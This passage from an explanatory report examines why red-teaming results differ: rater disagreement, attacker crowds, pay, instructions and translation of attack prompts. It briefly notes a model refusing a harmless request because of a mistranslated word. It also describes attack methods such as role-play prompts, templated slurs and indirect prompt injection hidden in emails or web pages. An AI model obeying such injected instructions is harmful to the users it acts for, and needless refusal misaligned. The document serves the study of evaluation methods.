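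| Study | What was judged | Raters | Scale | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success of an attack | Attacker and three reviewers | Five grades | Fleiss' kappa | 0.32 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success of an attack | Attacker and three reviewers | Yes or no | Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success of an attack | Three reviewers | Yes or no | Fleiss' kappa | 0.55 |
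| Rastogi and colleagues | Harm in an image | About 32 people per image, from a pool of 630 | Five grades | Average inter-rater reliability | 0.25 |
| Tang and colleagues | A phone agent's next action, representative cases | Two people | Three labels | Cohen's kappa | 0.78 |
| Tang and colleagues | A phone agent's next action, borderline cases | Two people | Three labels | Cohen's kappa | 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a response refuses | Three language models, in pairs | Yes or no | Cohen's kappa | 0.74–0.82 |
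| Wang and colleagues | Whether a response advances a harmful aim | Three language models, in pairs | Yes or no | Cohen's kappa | 0.49–0.61 |
| Wang and colleagues | Overall safety of a response | Three language models, in pairs | Five grades | Cohen's kappa | 0.16–0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues | How well a model restated the intent | Three language models, in pairs | Five grades | Cohen's kappa | 0.08–0.25 |

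The tasks in the table differ too much to show whether raters improved between 2022 and 2026. Within the two studies that used several scales, agreement was higher for yes-or-no questions than for five-grade scales. It was also higher when Wang's models judged whether a response was a refusal than when they judged whether it advanced a harmful aim. A vendor that reports agreement on refusals will probably look more reliable than one that reports agreement on harm, even if its raters are no better.

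### Ambiguous policies

Anthropic's 2022 exercise left "harmful" undefined, so some disagreement was inevitable, but raters also disagree when they have a written policy. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind and Google gave raters specific rules. The exercise produced 8,360 conversations, and two annotators judged each one on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken". The annotators also explained their ratings in writing, which helped the researchers see why the ratings differed.

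Annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule, and about conversations in which the attacker had told the model to adopt a prejudiced viewpoint. When a model behaved well at first and produced harmful content later, some annotators blamed the attacker for tricking it. In each case, two people could agree about everything the model had written and still reach different verdicts. Adding a sentence about fiction or provocation to the policy might help them agree, but reading more carefully would not.

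Tang and colleagues show how much safety ratings can depend on the rule alone. They took actions that phone agents had already produced and rescored them with labels based on a different rule about what an agent may do without asking the user. The share of actions scored as unsafe rose for all five models, including from 7.5% to 34.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 8.5% to 32.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Software did the scoring and the actions were identical, so carelessness and differences of background can't explain the change. Two careful raters applying different rules from this pair would disagree on at least a quarter of Gemini's actions.

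The choice of labels can hide a similar ambiguity. In the main test, the agent AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and the safe action in 19.0%, and did nothing useful in the rest. It was safe in 90.5% of cases under a policy that only requires avoiding harm, but in 19.0% under a policy that requires taking the safe action. Raters who can choose only "safe" or "unsafe", with no guidance on useless actions, have to decide for themselves which interpretation to use.

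### Inferring a rater's working policy

Written explanations like those in STAR take time, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, propose inferring each rater's own safety policy from the labels alone. They distinguish raters who misunderstood or mishandled the task, raters who interpreted an unclear policy differently, and raters who hold different values. The distinction matters because a developer can retrain a confused rater or rewrite an unclear rule, but neither will settle a conflict of values.

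The method starts with a list of concepts that may matter for safety, such as ammunition, which a language model helps to compile. Software marks which concepts are present in each conversation, without deciding whether they are harmful. A simple statistical model then learns which concepts predict that a particular rater will choose "unsafe". In one version, the probability of that verdict is

1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ))

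where *c*ⱼ is 1 if concept *j* is present and 0 if it isn't, *w*ⱼ is the weight that the rater seems to give it, and *b* sets the starting point. No weight can be negative, so a concept can only make "unsafe" more likely. The other version produces rules, each a combination of concepts, and predicts "unsafe" if a conversation matches any of them. Analysts can then compare two raters by listing the rules that apply to one and not the other.

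Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on language models because they could control what the models counted as safe. They told one to accept content about weapons and another to accept content about drugs, and the method recovered the difference from the labels. For the five language models in the main test, its accuracy on unseen items ranged from 71% to 83%, depending on the dataset and the version of the method, so it was sometimes below the 80% that the abstract says it exceeds. For the original human labels in one dataset, accuracy was about 90%. The rule-based version also found only 47% to 78% of the items that a given language model had labelled unsafe, so an inferred policy can leave out much of what an annotator objects to.

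The researchers then applied the method to people, using part of DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a public dataset in which a deliberately diverse group of raters judged conversations with a chatbot. In this part, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, and safety experts supplied a reference verdict for each conversation. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but the inferred rules suggested that some had flagged conversations because the user was being harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely.

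Other raters differed from the experts in ways that the instructions didn't clearly rule out. Some flagged responses that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, apparently because they saw this as tacit acceptance. Others objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called both kinds of response safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these differences to an ambiguous policy, but acknowledge that ambiguity is often hard to distinguish from conflicting values.

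The labels alone can't settle that question. A rater who flags every conversation with a hateful user may have misread the instructions or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't continue such a conversation at all, and the rule would look the same either way. With only 350 labels per person, some rules may also fit by chance. The method is most useful for finding raters and policy clauses that need a closer look, but someone would still have to ask the raters what they meant.

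### Missing expertise

Ordinary raters don't know enough to judge some transcripts. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of a request for detailed instructions on building a bomb or making methamphetamine. A rater who knows little about weapons or chemistry can't tell whether the model's answer would work, and the researchers didn't know whether their crowd workers had that knowledge. They suggested asking specialist organisations to test such topics, or letting workers flag transcripts that need an expert.

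Raters sometimes disagree because they don't know whether something in a response is true. The same dataset contains a cluster of 916 attacks that sought personal information. When the researchers checked responses that seemed to contain such information, they found that some of the addresses were invented, and they had difficulty verifying details such as social security numbers. A rater who sees only the transcript has even less information. If one rater assumes that a number is real and another assumes that it is made up, they will disagree about whether the model leaked anything.

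Agreement coefficients don't reliably detect this problem, because two lay raters may make the same mistake. Adding an expert could then lower the measured agreement while making the verdicts more accurate. Partly for this reason, Weidinger and colleagues assigned medical conversations to medical professionals and conversations about public affairs to fact-checkers. These examples show that expertise can change a verdict, but not how much of the disagreement across a whole exercise comes from a lack of it.

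### Carelessness

Raters may also disagree because some of them aren't trying. Ganguli and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers can earn more by finishing tasks faster, and found that some attackers used a template to write near-identical prompts. Raters have the same incentive, and clicking through transcripts is easier than inventing attacks.

The DICES project screened its raters for carelessness. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes three warning signs: disagreeing with other raters unusually often, giving the same answer repeatedly, and taking an unusually short or long time. Homan's team then checked the suspicious raters' answers by hand and removed 31 people. The team kept 104 raters for the 350 conversations that Oesterling and colleagues later used. Oesterling's team had 123, so they apparently included people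 whom Homan's team had judged unreliable, and some of the misunderstandings they found may have been carelessness.

The first of the three warning signs, frequent disagreement with other raters, is risky to rely on because a rater who often disagrees may be careless, but may also be the only person in the pool who recognises a particular slur. If an organiser removes frequent dissenters, agreement among the remaining raters will rise whether or not their verdicts are any better. The manual check reduces the risk of removing a good rater, but it depends on the judgement of whoever carries it out. A vendor that screens its raters this way should report agreement before and after the removals.

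Carelessness would have to be very common to explain most of the disagreement in the table. Suppose one rater in ten ignores the transcripts but uses the labels in the same proportions as everyone else. Only 81% of rater pairs then consist of two careful people, so the pool's kappa is 81% of what it would be among careful raters alone. Ganguli's reviewers had a kappa of 0.55, which would mean 0.68 among the careful ones. Carelessness would then account for less than a third of the gap between 0.55 and perfect agreement. Careless raters were probably rarer than one in ten among these reviewers, since they were a small group in regular contact with the researchers.

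Occasional mistakes by careful raters can matter more when a questionnaire is long. The DICES raters answered 16 to 24 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "unsafe" answer made the overall verdict unsafe. If a rater wrongly chose "unsafe" on 2% of the questions, and these mistakes were independent, 28% of harmless conversations would be rated unsafe with 16 questions and 38% with 24. A vendor that uses a longer form could therefore report more failures even if its raters are just as careful.

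### Differences of view

Careful raters who understand the same policy may still disagree about what is harmful. Homan and colleagues begin with a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. Only 23 Black and 25 White raters judged the conversation, so the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

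The full analysis by Homan and colleagues covers 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India. Their multilevel model accounts for the fact that many ratings come from the same person or concern the same conversation. They found that race, gender and age influence ratings in combination. For example, the effect of being a woman differs between ethnic groups. The combined effects were especially strong for South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous raters seemed particularly sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, but there were only ten of them.

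The STAR exercise tested whether people judge attacks on their own group differently. Attackers tried to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about groups defined by race, gender or both. Members of the group under attack annotated 62% of these conversations, and other people annotated the rest. For hate speech, in-group annotators judged that the model broke the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for out-group annotators, a statistically significant difference. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

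The size of the overall gap is uncertain because Weidinger and colleagues give two versions of it. In-group annotators saw a violation in 45% of cases in both, but the out-group figure is 30% in the text and 39% in the table. Neither version fits the separate results for the two rules, since an out-group rate of 41% on each can't produce a combined rate of 30% or 39%. The reported *p*-value of 0.01 seems more consistent with the smaller gap. In a standard test of two proportions, a 15-point gap would give that value with about 300 ratings, while a six-point gap would need about 1,900. The larger number is more plausible for an exercise with 8,360 conversations and a special focus on these two rules.

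The written explanations suggest that the two groups were also looking for different things. In-group annotators more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group annotators seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced statement, and more likely to accept a response because it contained a refusal or disclaimer. So in-group annotators were not stricter about everything. The researchers based these observations on a sample they read themselves, and the article gives no figures for them.

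In the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, the average differences between groups were real but small. On a scale from 0 to 4, women gave a mean score of 1.08 for how harmful they personally found the images, and men 0.85. The probability that a woman's score would exceed a man's was about 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The corresponding probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest.

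Rastogi and colleagues also calculated the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that membership makes no difference. The ratio was 1.04 for women and 1.12 for Black raters, and reached 1.38 for Black members of Generation Z. Most of the disagreement was therefore within the broad groups. Balancing two vendors' pools by gender and ethnicity would remove one source of difference between them, but raters within each pool would probably still disagree a lot.

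The wording of the question also affects how much groups of raters differ. When the raters estimated how harmful *other people* would find the images, rather than how harmful they found them themselves, the gap in average scores between Black and White raters shrank from 0.43 to 0.20, and the gap between women and men from 0.23 to 0.09. Everyone's scores also rose. A pool that reports its own reactions and a pool that predicts the public's reaction are measuring different things, even if both use a scale labelled "harmfulness".

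Experts trained on a safety policy also missed some harms. For about a quarter of the images, most of the experts chose "safe" while the diverse raters chose "unsafe", and the two groups differed most over bias and stereotypes. The diverse raters were often more lenient about violent images. In the earlier DICES study of text conversations, the experts tended to be stricter than the diverse raters overall. An in-house team can therefore be either stricter or more lenient than a crowd.

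### Noise or information

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between raters as a defect in the data. They have assumed that each transcript has a correct label, that individual raters sometimes get it wrong, and that a majority vote recovers it. This makes sense when the disagreement comes from carelessness or a misunderstanding. If three people check whether a response contains a working credit card number and one of them misreads a digit, there is no reason to keep the mistaken verdict.

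Weidinger and colleagues cite Aroyo and Welty (2015) and Plank (2022) for the opposing view that disagreement on subjective questions is information worth keeping. A majority vote can hide the judgement of the people a response would harm if few of them are among the raters. Oesterling and colleagues looked for such cases in DICES and, for most of the demographic groups they examined, found rules describing conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Millennials, for example, objected when a chatbot responded kindly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject to Mount Everest, while older raters were more likely to accept this.

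A majority vote can also enlarge the differences between pools. In the lynching example, 36% of the White raters and 70% of the Black raters called the conversation unsafe, a gap of 34 percentage points. A majority vote among three randomly chosen White raters would be "unsafe" about 30% of the time, compared with about 78% for three Black raters, a gap of nearly 49 points. Voting reduces random variation within each group, but it can't remove a difference that most members of the group share.

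Weidinger and colleagues argue against keeping every view on the grounds that red teaming has to produce clear safety recommendations. A developer must eventually decide whether to release the model, and a range of opinions doesn't settle that decision. They therefore asked a third annotator to review the widest disagreements, but kept all three ratings. They also argue that the people a response targets should have priority in judging it, because those people know the stereotypes better and their judgement is more legitimate. The second reason is a moral claim that agreement studies can't test, and a developer who rejects it could reasonably choose a different panel.

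One way to protect minority views is to flag a response if any group objects to it. Oesterling and colleagues similarly suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to a model of the majority's policy. This would catch harms that the majority overlooks, but it can only make the policy stricter. If ten groups each independently flagged a random 5% of harmless responses, the combined policy would flag about 40% of them. Real groups make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but developers would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

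A developer who needs a single decision about each response should have a decision rule, but has little reason to discard the individual ratings. One developer could decide in advance to fix any response that more than 30% of the targeted group considers harmful, and another could apply a 50% threshold to the same ratings. Each would get a clear answer, and readers could see how much of the difference between their success rates came from the threshold.

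Cost is the main obstacle to measuring disagreement among raters. DICES had between 60 and 104 raters for each conversation, while the exercises by Anthropic and Google DeepMind had two or three reviewers. If 59% of a population considers a response unsafe, as in the lynching example, three random raters will split two to one about 73% of the time. The organiser can't tell from that split whether a rater was careless, the rule was unclear or opinion is really divided. A cheaper option is to collect a few ratings for every transcript and many for a small random sample, which would at least show how often opinion is seriously divided.

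## How attackers from different crowds produce different attacks

Even if raters made no mistakes, the success rate would still depend on the attackers' skill, pay, instructions and tools, because raters judge only the transcripts that attackers produce.

### A few busy attackers

Anthropic's 2022 exercise shows how much members of a crowd can differ in output and skill. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. About 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. The researchers also used software to score the harm in each conversation, and estimated from the scores that some attackers were particularly effective.

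The success rate of such a crowd mostly reflects its busiest members. Suppose that 50 of the 324 attackers succeed 40% of the time and everyone else 20%. If those 50 write 80% of the attacks, the overall rate is 36%. If everyone writes the same number of attacks, the rate is 23%, with the same model and the same people.

The same study provides evidence that red-team results can be useful even when crowds are uneven. Ganguli and colleagues assigned attackers to models at random, then reanalysed the results with a statistical model that gave every attacker a separate baseline and adjusted for the platform and for how harmful the attacker's stated plan was. The main findings held, including that the hardest systems to attack were those that generated 16 responses and showed only the least harmful ones.

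This is good evidence that one crowd can rank several models fairly, even if a few people produce most of the attacks. It is much weaker support for comparing results from two vendors that share no attackers, because the two groups have no common baseline.

Public competitions have similar imbalances on a larger scale. Gray Swan, an AI security company, invites anyone to attack AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser on a user's behalf. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition with 464 participants and 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, who wrote it, acknowledge that a small number of skilled people influenced the results disproportionately.

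The later competition partly guarded against this by hiding the models' names behind aliases that differed between participants, so nobody could single out a famous model. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. That rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences between attackers alone can't easily explain a seventeenfold gap when so many people attacked both models, though participants chose how much effort to spend on each.

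Crowds also improve with practice. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because attackers had spent weeks learning what worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the later competition between the end of 2025 and August 2026. If the same people keep coming back, each new model is tested by more experienced attackers, and a rising success rate need not mean that models are getting worse at resisting attacks.

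### Experts and crowdworkers

In Anthropic's study, staff informally attacked the same kinds of model as the crowdworkers and succeeded by asking the model to play a malicious character, an approach missing from the crowd's attacks. This comparison is loose, since a fair test would give experts and crowdworkers the same model, instructions and hours. The crowd also did not try to obtain harmful computer code, even though the models' training data included code. Ganguli and colleagues, who ran the study, think domain experts might have tried this.

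These examples suggest that experts find different failures, but they don't show that experts succeed more often per attempt. An expert who spends a week on one difficult attack may well have a lower success rate than a crowdworker who repeats an easy one.

The difficulty of the task can also affect results more than the type of crowd does. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in September 2025 that drew 504 registrations and had 217 active players. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. The same group would seem brilliant or mediocre depending on which challenge a client looked at. The percentages leave out the 287 people who registered but never played, so they describe only people who were keen enough to start.

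### Time and pay

Exercises give attackers very different amounts of time. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. Conversations also differ in length. Most in Anthropic's exercise had one to four turns. In STAR, the Google DeepMind exercise, Weidinger and colleagues encouraged attackers to continue for 10 to 15 turns, and the average was 16.4.

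Effort also depends on how much the model resists. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers in the United States attacked GPT-5-Mini and a hardened version of it. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original and 11.7% with the hardened version. They made more attempts per task on the hardened version, so the success rate per task probably understates how much the hardening helped. A crowd that gave up after one refusal would have found a wider gap between the two models.

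Pay influences how attackers spend their time. Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and could finish at least two sets an hour. Finishing four would double a worker's hourly earnings, which helps explain the template attacks. One template asked for an insulting term for a given group that started with a given letter. By changing the group and the letter, a worker could produce dozens of attacks with almost no thought. These attacks tend to succeed or fail together, so the success rate comes to depend heavily on one template.

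Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but also the incentive to succeed quickly. Anthropic paid its Upwork attackers $20 an hour, and Weidinger and colleagues also paid for time. Competitions pay for results instead. The 2025 competition divided $171,800 among people who broke the most models, or broke them fastest or first. Prizes for quantity encourage attackers to reuse whatever works, while prizes for being first encourage them to try targets nobody has beaten.

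Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks on the same model and scenario before calculating their results. But they identified duplicates with a digital fingerprint of the text, which changes if even one character is different, so lightly edited copies would still have counted as separate attacks.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of pay. Anthropic's two platforms paid differently, but the comparison can't reveal much because only 17 attackers came from Upwork, and they may have differed from the others in many ways. The template attacks show that piece rates change behaviour, but they don't measure how much piece rates change success rates.

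### The wording of the brief

Two vendors may also give their attackers different instructions for the same job. Feffer, Qian and colleagues simulated the effect of such differences, using language models instead of human attackers. They took the instructions from five real exercises with people, including Anthropic's, and rewrote them to name one of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only the category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the most detailed added a particular poison. A language model wrote and refined 100 attacks for each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions. The researchers tried these attacks on five models, and another language model judged the responses.

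| Feature of the brief | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named vaguely | 18.3% |
| Harm named in moderate detail | 16.1% |
| Harm named in most detail | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

The effect of a more detailed brief varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, the attack success rate fell as the brief became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7% for the most specific version. The researchers suggest that a narrow target helps attackers focus, but hinders them if the model has strong safeguards against that kind of attack. An organiser therefore can't correct for a vague brief by assuming that it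 always shifts the success rate in the same direction.

The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than the table suggests. The researchers controlled which harm each brief named and in how much detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so any other difference among those sets could explain the gaps. The result for definitions may also not apply to human attackers. The researchers suspect that a formal definition can trigger a refusal, and if the attacking model is what refuses, a paid human might not react the same way.

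A precise harm policy should help raters agree, so a client has good reason to write one. But given the result for definitions, two vendors' success rates might differ simply because one showed the policy to its attackers and the other showed it only to its raters.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues also compared the effects of the brief and the model under attack. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the brief altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of model altered them by 1.31. Those factors would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%. Both estimates are rough because they cover only three kinds of harm and five models, but they suggest that the harm named in the brief can matter nearly as much as the model. The researchers state that simulations can't replace research with human participants.

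### Different campaigns, different topics

Anthropic asked its attackers to make the model behave badly, offered a short list of possible topics, and told them to use their creativity and stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. Letting attackers set their own limits is a sensible way to protect them, but it also means that the topics reflect what the crowd was willing to write about.

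Weidinger and colleagues compared the results of several such choices, using similar numbers of conversations from Anthropic's exercise, from STAR, from a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and from ordinary users who had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. Software placed the conversations on a map, with those of similar content close together, and divided the map into twenty clusters. Two reviewers labelled the clusters, and a third helped when they disagreed. The table gives the three largest clusters for each source.

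| Source | Largest cluster | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Requests for help with malicious acts, 21% | Creative writing and sexually explicit content, 16% | Crime and malicious use, 15% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Refusals and questions about AI training, 18% | Personal and financial data, 13% | Passwords, account security and stories, 12% |
| STAR, 2024 | Gender and race bias, 25% | Racism, 16% | Medical and wellness topics, 14% |
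| Users' flagged conversations, 2023 | Advice and recommendations, 30% | Images and software, 13% | Refusals and questions about AI training, 11% |

STAR's largest topic clusters match what its organisers asked for. Anthropic and DEF CON both gave more open-ended instructions, according to Weidinger and colleagues, yet their attackers focused on different topics. About 63% of the Anthropic conversations would have to move to another cluster to match the DEF CON mix of topics.

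Some of that difference may come from the models, because each campaign attacked different systems and the software mapped whole conversations, including the responses. DEF CON's largest cluster contains many refusals, so it partly reflects how the eight models there behaved. The first two reviewers also disagreed about its label, as they did for only one other cluster. The clusters for passwords and for explicit stories are better evidence of what attackers chose to pursue.

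Success rates depend partly on which topics attackers choose, because models resist some topics better than others. Ganguli and colleagues found that requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. A crowd that preferred to ask about violence would therefore make the model look less safe than a crowd that preferred to seek offensive language. None of the three red-teaming campaigns closely matched the conversations that real users had flagged, so their topic mixes are poor guides to how often ordinary people encounter harm.

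### How generated instructions steer attackers

In STAR, software assembled a separate set of instructions for each conversation, with up to five elements:

- the rule in the safety policy that the attacker should make the model break;
- how aggressive the attack should be, from low to high;
- the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information or entertainment;
- a topic, which the attacker chose freely but had to fix before starting;
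- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target.

The software picked the target group at random from four labels for race, three for gender, and eight combinations such as "Asian and female". As a result, the number of attacks on each of the 15 groups was fairly even. Attackers choosing for themselves might have neglected some groups.

This allowed the researchers to find that the model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about some groups of non-White women, although neither race nor gender made a difference on its own. A free-choice exercise could easily have missed this pattern, because it might have included few attacks on those combinations of race and gender.

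The method covered non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men less thoroughly because the organisers could not recruit enough attackers from those groups. Weidinger and colleagues doubt that people can keep track of many more than five elements. They argue that open-ended briefs don't produce broader coverage than structured ones, but they judged breadth by looking at the map, and the campaigns they compared differed in much more than their instructions.

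The exercise also tested whether people are better at attacking a model when the attack concerns their own group, since they may know the relevant stereotypes better. About half of the attacks on each group came from its own members. For hate speech and stereotypes combined, members succeeded in 41% of their attacks and other people in 35%. This gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), so it remains unclear whether members are better at these attacks.

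### What attackers can see and do

The interface can also change the success rate. In Anthropic's exercise, attackers saw two responses at every turn and picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues did this partly to find failures faster, and estimated that it gave attackers twice as many chances to find one. A crowd that saw one response at a time would probably have reported fewer successes against the same model.

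Attackers may also know more than a real criminal would. Dziemian and colleagues studied indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Participants could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover or guess much of this, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

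The earlier competition let people either plant instructions in this way or type their attack directly into the chat. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, for a combined rate of 12.7%. If the combined rate pools all the attacks, about a third of them were indirect. A crowd that split its attacks evenly between the two routes, with the same success rate on each, would have had a combined rate of 16.4%. Part of the gap between the routes may be due to the scenarios in which people used them, but a client who sees only the combined rate can't tell how much the attackers' preferences affected that rate.

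### When attackers decide what counts

In the later competition, attackers saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for an official verdict. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them. The judging software accepted 8,648, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Attackers who submit only obvious successes will have a higher rate per submission than those who submit everything. If an attacker fails to recognise a success and moves on, it is never counted.

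The exercises in this section therefore report rates of quite different things.

| Exercise | Attackers | Reward | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 crowdworkers | Per set of conversations, or hourly | Conversations that attackers called successful | About 35% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 members of the public | Share of $171,800 | Successes per user session | 12.7% |
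| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 members of the public | Share of $40,000 | Successes per attempt | 3.2% |
| *IH-Challenge* | 127 remote workers | Bounty for each task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | 36.2%, or 11.7% after hardening |
| Bozdemir and colleagues | 217 active players | Not stated | Players who solved a challenge | About 98% for the first, 34% for the last |

Having attackers rate their own attacks can change which model looks safer. Anthropic's models showed no clear trend with size in the attackers' ratings, but in the software's harm scores, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The software's scores weren't neutral, because Anthropic had trained those models to do well on the same kind of score. Both measures came from the same conversations, so a vendor using self-ratings and one using software scores could reach different conclusions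 from identical attacks. Weidinger and colleagues asked attackers for a first verdict but gave every conversation to separate annotators, which avoids relying on the attacker's opinion.

### Attackers who use language models

A client who pays for human attackers may not get attacks that humans wrote. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two crowd platforms in the summer of 2025. They looked for participants who copied questions and pasted in long answers, and asked participants whether they had used AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, though both groups had approval ratings above 98%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign that some were working together.

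Xu and Malkin could not confirm that the people they flagged had used a language model, and some of those who admitted it may have been clicking at random. Earlier estimates for crowd work are mostly lower. For example, Veselovsky and colleagues put the share at 33% to 46% for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk. Even if Xu and Malkin's figure is much too high, the gap between the platforms is too wide to be due to chance.

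The flagged answers were longer than the others and more alike. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, they averaged 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the rest. If the same happened in red teaming, a thousand attacks from such a crowd would expose fewer weaknesses than a thousand that people wrote themselves. Screening out the fastest workers would not help, since the people who appeared to use language models were, if anything, slower.

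Writing an attack is a different task from answering a survey, and using a language model could raise or lower a crowdworker's success rate. A general-purpose chatbot may refuse to help. In the simulation by Feffer, Qian and colleagues, the attacking model's first drafts failed, and the researchers had to use software that refined them over repeated tries. But *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a model trained for red teaming had a higher average success rate than human attacks in the same test environments. The human attacks came from an earlier competition, while the model wrote new ones for the test, and the researchers caution that the result doesn't show it is better than people in general.

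Nearly all the attackers in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise came from Mechanical Turk. If an organiser repeated the exercise there today, workers might use language models to write many of the attacks, and the organiser might mistake this change in the crowd for a change in the model being tested.

It can be hard to stop participants from using language models. Xu and Malkin asked a separate group of 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it, though in a group that small this could be luck. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copy and paste, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. A red-teaming organiser who blocked pasting might likewise get fewer machine-written attacks and more worthless ones.

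## What changes when language vendors and local teams do the testing

A developer that wants to test its model in Telugu usually needs outside help, because few of its own staff can write an attack in Telugu or read the response. It can hire a language vendor, or work with a university or government institute whose staff speak the language. Some language companies already run such tests. *A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs* (Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz, 2026) compared five models in English and Portuguese. Two of the three researchers work for Unbabel/TransPerfect, a translation company, and one aim of the study was to learn what new roles translators might take on as the technology develops.

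A client may ask an outside team to translate existing prompts, adapt them to local culture, write new ones, attack the model in conversation or rate the responses. Each task can change the attack success rate, even if the team does it well.

### Translating a prompt

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two models in ten languages. The evaluators noticed several cases where a small change in wording changed the result. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin* ("to copy"), which sounds more innocent, and the model responded differently.

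A mistranslation can also make a model look too cautious. Another prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish. In the Malay version, "Hello" became "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" isn't an English word, a reason that had nothing to do with safety.

To keep the versions alike, translators had to leave names, code, ciphers and most technical terms unchanged. This preserves attacks that depend on exact characters, but it produces prompts that mix two languages. Farsi runs from right to left and English from left to right, so mixed prompts often display inconsistently. The Canadian evaluators who handled Farsi could not tell how much the mixing affected the responses. They also noted that their prompts were in formal Farsi, while people may chat with a model in informal Farsi, which differs substantially.

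How a prompt is translated also matters. One of the three datasets in the exercise was originally Japanese. The Cantonese translator worked from the Japanese, but the Telugu translator worked from an English translation, so any error in the English carried over. In both cases, a native speaker corrected a machine-translated draft. The Cantonese drafts needed heavy correction because the software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin.

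Pandeiro and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 170 English requests into Portuguese, and a native speaker then checked that the two versions were equally harmful. This check could catch "forge" translated as "copy", but it relies on one person's sense of how harmful the two phrases are.

### Adapting a prompt

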